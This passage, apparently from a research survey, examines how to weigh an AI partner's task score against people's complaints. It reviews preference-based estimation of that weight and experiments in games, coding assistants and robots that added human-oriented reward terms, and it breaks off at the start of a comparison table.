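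*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (not the textbook of the same name), points out that choices between two options reveal only differences in reward. These differences are enough to rank policies. Using the ratio between a and b also removes the effect of inconsistency. A person whose a and b are both twice another's chooses more consistently but makes the same trade-off.

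This method puts both measures into one regression. To make score and complaints vary separately, developers could train agents with several values of λ and include pairs in which one partner scores higher and the other draws fewer complaints. Without such pairs, the method fails. Suppose a partner that scores two points more always draws one fewer complaint. Then Δcomplaints = −Δscore/2, and the formula becomes σ((a + b/2) × Δscore). Any values of a and b with the same a + b/2 fit equally well, however many people take part.

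In an invented example, novices have a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, and experts have a = b = 0.3. Novices therefore have a λ of 2.5 and experts a λ of 1. For the four policies from the weighted-sum example, the rewards are:

| Policy | Score | Complaints | Reward for novices (λ = 2.5) | Reward for experts (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| D | 19 | 3 | 11.5 | 16 |
| B | 18.5 | 1 | 16 | 17.5 |
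| C | 17 | 0 | 17 | 17 |

Training with the novices' weight selects C, and training with the experts' weight selects B. The model predicts that only 55% of novices would choose C over B, and only 54% of experts would choose B over C. But 80% of novices would choose C over A, the policy with the highest score, and 61% of experts would choose B over A. In this example, moving away from pure score maximisation matters more than choosing exactly the right λ.

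In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of model to real choices. In their game, a person and an AI catch moving targets worth different numbers of points and add their scores together. Each of the 287 participants played three-minute rounds with two of five agents, first with at most 5 targets on the screen and then with at most 15, or the reverse. After each pair of rounds, they chose the agent they preferred.

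One agent ignored what the person was doing. Another, called Omit, used the same planning but avoided targets the person was already going to catch. When there were few targets, participants chose the first agent in only 20% of its pairings and Omit in 65%. The two had similar team scores, so a developer in this position hardly needs λ to choose the more considerate agent.

The regression included "steals", which are targets that the person marked first but the AI caught. When there were few targets, the coefficient was −0.745 for steals (95% interval −1.105 to −0.349) and 0.325 for the AI's score (95% interval −0.196 to 1.221). The ratio of their sizes gives a λ of about 2.3 in the regression's units, but the interval for the score includes zero, so the data are compatible with almost any larger value. Participants clearly disliked steals, but the data are too imprecise to show how many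 points they would give up to avoid one.

The weight also seems to depend on the situation. With up to 15 targets on the screen, the same people's choices depended much less on steals (−0.201) and more on how unequal the two players' scores were. The scores and the countable behaviour together predicted 62% of choices correctly, while participants' questionnaire ratings predicted 84% with few targets and 81% with many. A λ for countable complaints therefore covers only part of what people base their choices on.

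McKee and colleagues provide some evidence that b is above zero. In all three of their experiments with the coin game, perceived warmth predicted people's preferences even when the regression included the score.

The stakes affect λ too. If people chose a partner for further games that paid them for each point, as Siu and colleagues' games did, *a* would partly reflect the value of the money, and λ would probably be lower than for people playing for fun. The choice should have a consequence, as in McKee and colleagues' third experiment, but ideally the same consequence it would have in normal use.

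Siu and colleagues already have most of the data needed for a first estimate of the weight, in the scores, button presses and direct comparisons from their experiment. Their published analysis doesn't fit a model of this kind. The estimate might be very uncertain because the experiment used existing agents, but it would at least be based on comparisons between partners that the same person had played with.

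### Uncertainty in the ratio

Dividing by an uncertain number can produce a very uncertain result. Economists have the same problem when they estimate how much people would pay for something, such as cleaner water, by dividing its coefficient in a choice model by the cost coefficient. *A new baseline model for estimating willingness to pay* (Carson and Czajkowski, 2019) shows that the standard error of this ratio is undefined if the cost coefficient could be arbitrarily close to zero.

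In their example, both coefficients are estimated at 1 with a standard error of 0.51, so each is just significant at the 5% level. The usual formula gives a 95% interval from 0 to 2 for the ratio, but simulating it from the same assumptions gives a range from about −0.5 to 4.3. They cite a rule from the statistician D. J. Finney that the usual formula is adequate only if the coefficient in the denominator is at least 8.75 times its standard error.

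Hole (2006), however, found in *A comparison of approaches to estimating confidence intervals for willingness to pay* that the usual formula and two alternatives were reasonably accurate in most cases on simulated data and gave similar results. The formula was the most accurate on well-behaved data, while bootstrapping, which repeats the estimate on random resamples of the data, did better on noisy data. Carson and Czajkowski reply that most simulation studies, including one that Hole published in 2007, assumed a bottom coefficient far from zero. That assumption is unlikely to hold in a small experiment on AI partners, because the score has so far had only a weak effect on people's opinions.

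Their own solution is to write the bottom coefficient as e^δ and estimate δ, which forces the coefficient to be positive. For λ, this means assuming that people never prefer a lower score when complaints are equal. The assumption seems safe in Hanabi, where all players share the points, and it substantially narrows the interval in small samples. But λ can still be huge if people barely care about the score.

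The example of the invented experts shows roughly how many choices developers need. Suppose the partners in every pair differ by 3 points and 2 complaints, and in half of the pairs the partner with the higher score also draws more complaints. With 100 independent choices, the 95% interval for λ runs from about 0.3 to 2.2 (using Fieller's method, which allows for the lopsided uncertainty of a ratio). Some weights in that range select A, some select B and others select C. With 400 choices, the interval is about 0.6 to 1.46, and every value in it selects B. Finney's rule would require about 510 choices. Separate estimates for novices and experts would need that many from each group, and several choices by one person provide less information than the same number by different people.

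Developers who know something about people's weights in advance can estimate them from less data. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) start by assuming that all objectives probably matter equally, then update that assumption with each choice a person makes. In simulations with only 10 or 25 choices per person, their 90% intervals contained the true weights about 89% of the time. The simulated people followed exactly the model and starting assumptions that the method uses, so real people would probably fit less well. Shen and colleagues also prove that the uncertainty depends on more than the number of choices, because choices give no direct information about a combination of objectives that never differs between the options.

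Choosing the pairs carefully makes each answer more useful. In the user study in *CRED* (2026), participants compared six pairs of robot paths per task, and better-chosen pairs led to more accurate weights. For the navigation task, the researchers set the correct weights in advance, counting distance on asphalt five times as heavily as path length. The study therefore tests how well a program can recover known weights and doesn't show what trade-off the participants would have made themselves.

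### Mistakes in the model of choice

The logistic model assumes that people consider both score and complaints. Someone who looks only at the final score will appear not to mind complaints, even if the partner's behaviour would irritate them in daily use. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) addresses this with a separate attention value for each feature in each question. A value of zero removes the feature from the calculation, so the program doesn't treat ignoring a feature as indifference to it. But the program makes an assumption about attention before it asks, and a wrong assumption would distort the weights in a different way.

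People also tend to give rare disasters more weight than their probability justifies. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, simulated people with this tendency choosing between the actions of a robot moving through a crowd. For the more risk-sensitive people, a 1% chance of a bad outcome counted about as much as a 12% chance should. A standard learner, which assumed people weigh outcomes by their true probabilities, attributed this extra weight to how people valued the outcomes. It chose worse actions than a learner that also estimated attitudes to risk. When the simulated people weighed probabilities correctly, the standard learner did better because it had less to estimate.

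A Hanabi partner that occasionally discards the last copy of an essential card could cause the same problem. If people reject it because of that memorable move, the regression would raise b, and training would penalise every minor complaint too heavily. Developers could count serious and minor complaints separately, but each new count needs its own coefficient and more data.

### A break-even point instead of a weight

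For a program that makes suggestions, developers can decide how likely a suggestion must be to succeed before it is worth showing, which can be easier than deciding how many points a complaint is worth. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes this approach. Cursor Tab predicts and displays a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the program should sometimes display nothing.

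In their example, the program should make a suggestion only if it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. It gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for making the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive exactly when p is above 25%. For any other threshold t, rewards of 1 − t and −t have the same effect. A rejected suggestion then costs t/(1 − t) times as much as an accepted one earns, and this ratio does the job of λ:

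| Threshold for suggesting | Cost of a rejection, relative to the gain from an acceptance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1/9 |
| 25% | 1/3 |
| 50% | 1 |

Cursor trained its Tab model on the reactions of real users. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next training step. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the model mostly stopped making suggestions that users would have rejected. For example, if users had accepted 30% of the previous model's suggestions, rejections would have fallen by about 30%.

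This is good evidence that a penalty for unwanted help can work in a product without making it less useful, but weaker evidence for the particular weight. Jackson and colleagues use 25% as an illustration and don't explain how they chose their real target. Their actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more. They don't compare several thresholds or report whether programmers liked the new model better.

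Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar, who found that GitHub Copilot hid suggestions with a score below 15%. Their best guess is that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. If so, Copilot weighted a rejection about 18% as heavily as an acceptance, roughly half the weight in Cursor's example.

Researchers could apply the same idea to Hanabi by showing players a move that looks like a blunder and asking how many extra points it would have to earn for them to accept it from a partner. An average answer of two points would suggest a λ of 2. People may answer such questions differently from how they choose after a real game, so the answers would be better used to check the choice experiment than to replace it.

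### Learned weights in robot navigation

Robots that move among people face a similar trade-off, because a wider path around someone is more comfortable for that person but takes longer. Several groups have learned rewards from preferences in this setting, but those preferences don't always determine the balance between comfort and speed. *HALO* (2025) learned a reward from human judgments of robot behaviour but set its weight by hand, at one-fifth relative to the terms for reaching the goal.

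In *SPLC*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) generated their "social preference" labels with fixed rules. A path segment without a collision always beats one with a collision. If both segments have a collision or neither does, the one that makes more progress towards the goal gets a preference of 0.7 against 0.3. Entering the danger zones around pedestrians can shift these numbers by less than 0.1, so the faster segment still wins however often the robot gets too close to people. The researchers therefore chose the trade-off between speed and comfort in the trained reward.

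In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) let people state their preferences in ordinary language, for example by asking the robot to stay further away. Language models turn the request and a camera image into four weights between 0 and 1, for efficiency, distance from objects, distance from people and speed. The robot's policy takes these weights as an input, so the robot can change its behaviour without retraining.

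The researchers ran the robot five times in each of three places with its normal settings and five times with a request for maximum distance from people:

| Place | Average distance from people (m) | Path length (m) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 1.01 → 1.25 | 2.82 → 2.66 | 0.23 → 0.17 |
| Home | 1.42 → 2.01 | 3.26 → 3.88 | 0.24 → 0.09 |
| Supermarket | 0.94 → 1.23 | 2.31 → 3.28 | 0.20 → 0.12 |

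In the supermarket, about 30 cm of extra distance made the path 42% longer, while in the office a similar gain came with a slightly shorter path. Someone who asks for more space can't know in advance how it will affect the path, and might withdraw the request after seeing the robot move slowly through the shop. In the user study, 24 people gave high ratings to the rules and explanations that the language models produced. But the robot never acted on their weights in that study, so they couldn't judge the trade-off. If people chose between complete runs, their choices would reflect both the comfort and the delay.

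### Whose weight to use

With a single weight for everyone, some partners get a policy they wouldn't have chosen. If developers average the invented λ values of 2.5 for novices and 1 for experts, they get 1.75, and training selects C. By the experts' weight, C is half a game point worse than B. If the developers choose B instead, novices lose a full point by their own weight. C therefore has the smaller maximum loss, but a system meant mainly for experts should use B. Averaging a and b across the groups before calculating λ gives 1.6 instead of 1.75, and with other policies that difference could change which one is selected.

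Some differences between people may be stable enough to justify personal weights. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026), 32 volunteers walked towards a robot in a hallway and rated their comfort from 1 to 5 in five consecutive trials. The average rating didn't rise as they got used to the robot, and the spread between people stayed fairly constant. The researchers take this as a sign of consistent individual differences. But the spread could also stay constant if different people gave the low ratings each time, so consistency in each person's ratings across trials would be stronger evidence.

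Estimating a complete reward function for every user would take far too much data. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) and *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) instead use data from many users to train a shared set of features, then estimate only a short list of weights for each new user. For a Hanabi partner, the model that predicts complaints would be shared, and a and b would be set for each user.

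Shen and colleagues also avoid training a separate model for each set of weights. They train one language model per objective and combine the models in proportion to a person's estimated weights. When the weights were estimated from 100 choices by each simulated person, those simulated people preferred the combined model's output to that of an equal mixture in 92% of decided comparisons for summaries of X-ray reports, 77% for image captions and 64% for stories. Most of the evidence comes from language models playing people, but a small test on humans showed a similar pattern.

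Collecting people's preferences takes much longer in some tasks than in others. Participants in the 241-person Hanabi study took 30 to 90 minutes to play eight games and complete the questionnaires. At that pace, a player would need roughly one to four hours to choose between two partners ten times, playing one game with each partner before each choice. A programming tool can collect ten reactions during a morning of normal work. A Hanabi agent could start with the weight for players of similar experience and adjust it gradually. Data from the 93 more experienced participants could provide a first estimate of the weight for experts, and Siu and colleagues mention analysing their data by experience as future work.

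Personal weights don't help when one action affects several people. *LEMUR* (2026) trains agents with several teachers, each with their own trade-off between objectives. It learns one reward per teacher, and a second set of weights determines how much each teacher counts. We can't learn this second set from the teachers' choices, because each teacher reveals only their own trade-off. A supermarket robot has this problem whenever the customer it is serving wants speed and the shoppers it passes want more room.

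## What happened when agents were trained this way

Siu and colleagues did not train an agent on the reward they proposed for Hanabi, and neither did any of the experiments below. The closest Hanabi agent comes from *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), which kept an agent close to a model of human play. In teams with a varied group of people, that agent scored higher than human experts did. Experts who played repeatedly also scored higher with it than with an agent trained only to play well with an imitation of human players. These scores don't show whether people found the agent pleasant to play with.

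Five other experiments added a term for the human partner to the reward. In all five, the researchers set the weights by hand, sometimes after trial runs, instead of estimating them from people's choices. The results therefore show the benefits and drawbacks such a reward can have, but not whether any of the weights was right. Most of these rewards give the agent a bonus for treating its partner well instead of a penalty for treating them badly. This makes little difference mathematically, because losing a bonus lowers the agent's total reward as much as a penalty of the same size.

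### Helping one player in Honor of Kings

In the video game Honor of Kings, two teams of five fight, and a team wins by destroying the crystal in the other team's base. Tencent's Wukong agent learned to win these matches and can beat players in the top 1%. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, asked 30 experienced players what they wanted from a match. The most popular answer, ahead of winning, was a high MVP score, which rates a player's own performance. Players also wanted to take part in team fights, collect resources and have "highlights", such as killing several opponents in quick succession.

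The researchers turned these four goals into a human reward. For example, the agent gained 1 point when the human killed an opponent, lost 1 when the human died and gained 2 for a highlight. One version of the agent simply added this to the reward for the task:

R = task reward + α × human reward

The researchers set α, which acts as the acceptability weight, to 2. The resulting agent helped its partner reach the four goals. It followed the partner around for the entire match, which raised the partner's participation and highlights but made the agent win far fewer games. Its win rate was so low that the researchers didn't test it with people.

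Gao and colleagues blame the way this reward gives credit. A good player kills opponents without any help, and an agent that happens to be standing nearby collects the reward anyway. They therefore credited the agent only for what it added. First, the original Wukong agent played alongside a program that imitates human players, while a neural network learned to predict how much human reward the player would earn from any situation. This prediction served as a baseline for training the new agent:

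gain = human reward earned from this point on − human reward expected with the original agent

The credit for each action was then

task advantage + α × (gain − typical positive gain)

The task advantage is how much better the action turned out for the task than the agent expected. The typical positive gain is the average gain in that situation when the agent's behaviour helps.

In an invented example, the player would earn 5 points of human reward with the original agent, and the typical positive gain is 2. If the player still earns 5 points while the new agent trails behind, the gain is 0, and the human part of the credit is 2 × (0 − 2) = −4. If the new agent's help raises the player's reward to 8, the gain is 3, and this part of the credit is 2 × (3 − 2) = 2.

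In 10,000 simulated games, the agent trained on gains won only slightly less often than Wukong. It also helped its simulated partner more than the trailing agent did on most of the four goals, though both agents had the same human reward and computing resources.

It's less clear why the change worked. The baseline and the typical gain depend on the situation but not on what the agent does next, so subtracting them doesn't, on average, change which actions this kind of training favours. The version that trailed the player also already subtracted a baseline of its own. Gao and colleagues mention a filter that removes cases without a positive gain, which could make a real difference. The weight, α, may have mattered too. The researchers tried several values but report the results only for the agent trained on gains, so a smaller α might have stopped the other agent from trailing the player.

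They chose α = 2 based on those trials. Larger values helped the simulated partner more but lowered the win rate, and very large values hurt even the partner's MVP score. Half of the training games included no simulated human, to preserve the agent's original skill.

The researchers then tested the agent with 30 participants, 15 from the top 1% of players and 15 from the top 30%. Each participant played 20 matches with either four Wukong agents or four of the new agents as teammates, without knowing which. Participants received $5 per match and another $2 for a win. After each match, they rated their teammates from 1 to 5.

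| | Top 1%, with Wukong | Top 1%, with new agent | Top 30%, with Wukong | Top 30%, with new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| Player's MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Reasonable behaviour (rating) | 2.81 | 4.06 | 2.03 | 3.60 |
| Overall preference (rating) | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

Players preferred the new agent to Wukong by more than one point on a five-point scale, a gap much larger than the uncertainty in the ratings. They also found Wukong's behaviour less reasonable, although Wukong won slightly more often. This matches the assumption behind Siu and colleagues' proposal that moves that raise the score can look senseless to a partner.

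The loss in win rate is less certain. The percentages are consistent with 150 matches per agent in each group, which would mean 78 wins versus 70 for the top players and 51 versus 45 for the others. Differences of eight and six wins could easily be due to chance. The simulated games are better evidence that the new agent wins less often, because there were many more of them.

The instructions may have enlarged the difference in ratings. Participants read beforehand that their AI teammates would help them achieve their individual goals, which only the new agent had learned to do. Players who expected only competent teammates might have judged Wukong less harshly. Still, some of the participants' complaints about Wukong resemble those about Other-Play in Hanabi. One participant wrote that Wukong's agents "frequently left me feeling isolated and undervalued".

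Gao and colleagues also built a version of the agent that switches between helping its partner and trying to win. The original agent estimates how well a match is going. When this estimate, converted to a common scale, is above a threshold ξ, the new version helps the human with their goals. When it's below, the agent ignores those goals and concentrates on winning. At ξ = 0 it always helps, and at ξ = 1 it never does. In simulated matches, raising ξ increased the win rate and reduced the partner's individual results. Making the acceptability weight depend on how the match is going seems sensible for a game people want to win, but the researchers report results for the switch only from simulated matches.

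### Paying for good questions

Language-model agents can annoy users by asking too many questions, or by asking none and solving the wrong problem. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to ask only useful questions, in the way each user prefers. In the programming task, the agent had to find which functions in a codebase needed changing to fix a reported problem. In the research task, it had to answer a difficult question by searching a collection of documents.

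To make questions necessary, the researchers had a language model shorten the requests, from an average of 194 words to 11 for programming and from 97 to 18 for research. A simulated user had the full version and answered the agent's questions. The reward was the sum of three parts:

- **Task:** the quality of the answer, from 0 to 1.
- **Question effort:** a bonus of 0.05 if the full request contained the answer to every question, a penalty of 0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer, and a penalty of 0.5 for each question that would take extra work, such as reading code.
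- **Preferences:** a bonus of 0.05 for following the user's stated preference about questions, and a penalty for violating it. The penalty was 1 for asking anything when the user wanted no questions, for example.

One question that makes the user read code therefore cancels half the reward for a perfect solution. Sun and colleagues chose these values after trial runs. Without bonuses or penalties, the agent asked 4.65 questions on average, and 51% were good. With penalties alone, it asked 0.81, and 90% were good. With both, it asked 1.10, and 93% were good. The trial runs show that these values lead the agent to ask sensible questions, but they don't show that users would accept half a solution to avoid one hard question.

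The researchers also limited the total reward to between 0 and 1, which changes the effect of the penalties. The table shows invented sessions in which the agent follows the user's preference.

| Session | Sum of the three parts | Reward after the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect solution, one easy question | 1.10 | 1 |
| Perfect solution, one question that takes extra work | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Failure, one easy question | 0.10 | 0.10 |
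| Failure, one question that takes extra work | −0.45 | 0 |
| Failure, three questions that take extra work | −1.45 | 0 |

When the agent succeeds at a task, asking a laborious question lowers its reward by 0.45. When it fails, the penalty is only 0.10, and further questions don't reduce the reward any more. The agent therefore has little reason to spare the user questions on tasks it's likely to fail, which are probably the ones where users have the least patience.

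To find out what each part contributed, Sun and colleagues trained the same model with different combinations. These are the results for the programming task, all out of 100:

| Reward used in training | Task score | Sessions with only easy questions | Sessions that followed the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Task only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Task and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 |
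| Task and question effort | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

The middle column shows the researchers' measure of proactivity. A session also fails this measure if the agent answers a vague request incorrectly without asking anything. The last column includes only sessions in which the agent asked a question.

Training on the task alone made the agent much better at the task and worse at following preferences. Adding the other two parts of the reward brought large improvements for users and lowered the task score by only half a point. In the research task, the full reward gave a slightly higher task score than the task reward alone (26.6 against 25.5). Sun and colleagues suggest that agents without an incentive to ask good questions ask many poor ones and fail to identify what is blocking their progress.

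The two user-related parts of the reward interfered with each other. The agent asked easy questions in 87.2% of sessions when a reward for doing so was the only addition to the task reward, but in 75.6% when it was also rewarded for following preferences. A single acceptability penalty can hide such a conflict because it combines different kinds of annoyance into one number.

The agent had trained only to find the right functions, but it also got better at repairing code when requests were vague, with its success rate on 100 full repair tasks rising from 29% to about 36%. With the original detailed requests, its success rate fell from 55.8% to about 53%. That drop of about three tasks may be chance, but a small loss would be plausible when the agent has nothing left to ask.

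Some of the preferences are artificial. The eight that the researchers kept out of training include preferences for questions in capital letters, without commas, or containing a joke. Following them shows that the agent can obey an unusual instruction. An acceptability penalty is harder to get right, because partners rarely say in advance what will irritate them.

The researchers also tested the agent with people, which matters because simulated users are easier to please. They recruited 33 participants with programming experience for 300 sessions, covering 100 programming tasks with each of three models:

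| Model | Problems solved | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70% | 3.45 |
| Model trained on all three parts | 71% | 3.75 |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 3.79 |

The trained model solved far fewer problems than GPT-5 but satisfied people almost as well. It solved nearly the same share of problems as the starting model, yet people rated it 0.30 higher. That difference is hard to explain by success alone, and it supports the idea that training can improve how people experience an agent without improving its results.

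The training didn't work entirely as planned. The model asked questions in 98% of sessions, and participants considered the number about right in 79% of cases. But it asked more high-effort questions than the other two models did, even though its reward had penalised them. The researchers attribute this partly to differences between simulated and real users in what counts as effort. Some participants complained about excessive or generic questions, and about an agent that went in circles when they couldn't provide a detail.

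Each participant completed about nine sessions on average, so the ratings are not all independent. Participants could also see the full problem description and a correct fix. A programmer working on their own code has no correct fix to consult and would probably find the same questions more tiresome. But they would also suffer more if the agent failed to ask and changed the wrong thing.

### A small charge for the user's effort

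In Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, the reward contains a much smaller charge, for the length of the whole conversation:

R = task score − 0.01 × effort

The assistant helped a simulated user with competition mathematics, programming and writing. The task score and effort both run from 0 to 1. Effort is a weighted sum of the number of turns (50%), the length of the assistant's messages (40%) and the length of the user's messages (10%), each relative to a maximum.

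Before showing a draft, the assistant predicts how the user will reply. If it predicts that the user will be dissatisfied, it revises the draft, up to three times, and shows only the last version. During training, the simulated user also replies to the hidden drafts, so the assistant can learn from the difference between the predicted and actual replies. Hidden drafts don't count as effort.

The researchers trained the assistant with and without the penalty for effort. Task scores are out of 100, and reply figures cover only conversations in which the user replied at least once.

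| | Mathematics | Programming | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score without the charge | 82.16 | 54.42 | 19.18 |
| Task score with the charge | 79.62 | 51.05 | 19.08 |
| User replies without the charge | 2.23 | 2.98 | 5.00 |
| User replies with the charge | 2.24 | 2.57 | 3.89 |

The penalty reduced the number of replies by 14% in programming and 22% in writing. In mathematics, it did not change the number of replies, but the assistant's messages became much shorter. In writing, where every conversation had run to the limit of six turns, users saved more than one reply per conversation with almost no downside.

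The losses in the other two subjects, 2.5 and 3.4 points, are larger than the formula should allow. Effort can't exceed 1, so the charge can't exceed 0.01, or one point on the 100-point scale. If training found the best policy for each reward, the charge could lower the task score by at most one point, by the same argument that limited the loss for robots with a trust bonus. Chance may explain the larger losses, since the standard errors of the individual scores are about 1.6 points in mathematics and 3.1 in programming.

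The training method may also have amplified the penalty for effort. It produces a group of conversations for the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group has two conversations that both solve the problem, one with an effort of 0.3 and the other with 0.5. Their rewards are 0.997 and 0.995, which become +0.71 and −0.71. These values would be the same if the second conversation had failed. So when every conversation in a group has the same task score, even a tiny penalty for effort pushes the agent as hard as the difference between success and failure would.

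Real groups are larger, but the same thing happens whenever all the conversations succeed or all fail, which must be common in mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. Sun and colleagues' training also divides by the group's standard deviation. Developers who use such methods can't assume that the weight in the formula is its effective weight in training, so they need to measure the trade-off afterward.

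Training the assistant to predict user replies helped users without the same trade-off. With the penalty in place, adding this training reduced user replies by 8% in programming and 17% in writing, and raised the task score in all three subjects. A penalty in the reward only affects which policy is selected from those training can find. Learning to anticipate complaints makes better policies available, so it can sometimes improve both the result and the user's experience.

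Zeng and colleagues also tested whether asking more questions would help. The trained assistant had almost stopped asking questions in mathematics and programming (0% and 2.9% of its actions), but still asked them often in writing (32.7%), where requests were less specific. When the researchers encouraged it to keep trying all its options, it asked more questions and scored lower in every subject. Sun and colleagues' agent did benefit from asking more, but the requests it received left out far more information. Rewarding questions in general would therefore be a poor way to reward considerate behaviour.

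All the users in this experiment were simulated. The penalty also measures only how much people read and write, so the assistant receives a smaller penalty for an infuriating mistake that draws one short reply than for three friendly exchanges that the user enjoyed.

### Friendlier agents that take longer

The agents in *CollabBench* trained with simulated partners, and a language-model judge rated each step. The general formula rewards a message as much as a perfect rating, but the researchers scaled these rewards differently in the actual training runs. A message earned 0.01, a twenty-fifth of the 0.25 for a perfect rating, so agents gained little by sending empty messages. An invalid action incurred a penalty of 0.1.

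The agent also earned a reward for finishing quickly. In the game about fetching household objects, this reward was

exp(−0.025 × (steps − 40))

for games longer than 40 steps, and 1 for shorter ones. A game of 58 steps earns 0.64 and a game of 72 steps earns 0.45. The training method calculated separate learning signals from speed and from the quality of the collaboration, and gave the two equal weight.

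The researchers trained one agent on both rewards and another on speed alone. The table gives the results for the agent in each of the game's two roles. A language-model judge gave the ratings, which have a maximum of 5.

| Agent | Steps to finish | Helpfulness | Trustworthiness | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.5 / 90.0 | 1.22 / 1.04 | 2.58 / 2.19 | 2.50 / 2.30 |
| Trained on speed alone | 58.4 / 54.6 | 1.00 / 0.38 | 2.58 / 1.59 | 2.45 / 1.41 |
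| Trained on both rewards | 71.6 / 63.7 | 1.43 / 1.45 | 3.03 / 3.02 | 3.33 / 3.02 |

Both kinds of training made the agent faster, but the agent trained on both rewards needed 9 to 13 more steps (17 to 23%) than the one trained on speed alone. This was the clearest drawback in any of these experiments. Part of the difference arises because sending a message uses a step under the rules. The agent trained on speed alone gradually stopped sending messages and played as if it had no partner.

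The variety of partners also mattered, since an agent has few chances to learn patience with a partner that never hesitates or worries. An agent trained with partners who had no assigned personality finished in about 56 steps, but its helpfulness scores were only 0.61 and 0.68, lower than before training.

The judge's ratings alone are weak evidence, since the agent was trained to score well with a judge that used similar criteria. The researchers therefore had 15 people play with all three agents. People finished significantly faster with either trained agent than with the untrained one, and gave the agent trained on both rewards substantially higher ratings for helpfulness, trustworthiness and empathy. They described the agent trained on speed alone as efficient but cold.

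The researchers conclude from this study that the reward for good collaboration doesn't seriously affect efficiency. But the simulated games show a difference of 10 steps, which a study of only 15 people spread over three household tasks could easily miss. It's also unclear whether people would mind the delay. Participants rated the slower agent higher, but the published results don't include their choice of agent for another game, which would have shown how they weigh speed against warmth.

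### A fairness reward that felt unfair

All the rewards so far depend on someone having correctly identified what people want. Chang, Baraka and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams*, tested a reward based on a mistaken idea of what people want, then tried to correct it. A simulated robot in a virtual bakery assigned two people cookies to decorate, one kind easy and the other difficult. The robot knew how fast each person was at both kinds and how much they liked the decorations.

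The task was small enough for the researchers to calculate the best policy for each reward without trial-and-error learning. Failures must therefore come from the reward or the assumptions behind it, rather than from poor training, as they might in the larger experiments.

One policy maximised efficiency by giving people the work they were fastest at. The other maximised a measure of fairness designed to balance both the teammates' contributions, given their abilities, and their enjoyment of the work. Six participants worked with both policies. Each believed their teammate was a person in the next room, but it was a computer program with abilities and preferences chosen to make the two policies differ.

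According to the formula, participants should have rated the fair policy 7 out of 7 for overall fairness. They rated it 3.33, compared with 2.67 for the efficient policy. Teams also decorated fewer cookies under the fair policy, 19.2 compared with 24.6. When asked whether people got to do what they were best at, participants rated the efficient policy slightly higher.

The formula balanced contributions by taking work away from the more capable person. In an earlier study by Chang and colleagues, people judging as supervisors found such a division fair. But the most capable participants in the new study wanted to do more of what they were good at. They also considered how difficult the tasks were, which the formula did not account for.

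For the next version, the researchers used the psychologist J. Stacy Adams's theory of equity, in which a division is fair if everyone gets the same return on what they contribute. For each person, they divided the enjoyment of the assigned work by the person's ability, and defined unfairness as the difference between the two results. The new reward combined this with efficiency:

R = 0.70 × efficiency + 0.30 × (1 − unfairness)

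This corresponds to an acceptability weight of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43, in the form used for the Hanabi proposal. The researchers cite earlier findings that people want robots to consider their preferences as long as the team doesn't lose too much efficiency, but these findings don't give a specific number.

Seven new participants tried this policy and the efficient one. All were more capable than their simulated teammate, and on average they strongly preferred the cookies they were slow at. The efficient policy gave them the work they were fastest at in all eight rounds. The new policy did so in 4.4 rounds on average and gave them their preferred work in the other 3.6.

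| | Efficient policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cookies decorated by the team | 16.3 | 14.5 |
| Fairness regarding abilities (out of 7) | 5.57 | 5.14 |
| Fairness regarding preferences (out of 7) | 3.71 | 5.14 |
| Overall fairness (out of 7) | 4.86 | 5.00 |

Participants noticed that the new policy took account of preferences, but their overall judgment hardly changed, and the team produced 11% fewer cookies. The researchers asked only the last four participants which robot they would like to work with next time, and they split evenly. On this evidence, the added fairness was not clearly worth the lost output, even to people who got more of the work they preferred.

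These studies had only six and seven participants, so they can only suggest where a reward goes wrong. Participants also worked with the efficient policy first, so they had more practice by the time they worked with the other one, which may have hidden part of the loss in output. Participants rated both policies higher for overall fairness in the second study than in the first, possibly because only in the second did the researchers explain beforehand what each robot considered.

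In simulations, the reward made a substantial difference when the more capable person disliked the work they were good at and the other person liked theirs. When both people preferred what they did best, the efficient policy and the new one assigned work the same way. A developer who tested only such teams would see no effect from considering people's preferences.

### Gains and losses compared

The table compares each agent or policy with the closest version that lacked the added term. The measures differ too much to rank the experiments.

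| Experiment | What the researchers added | What improved | What it cost | Who took part in this comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
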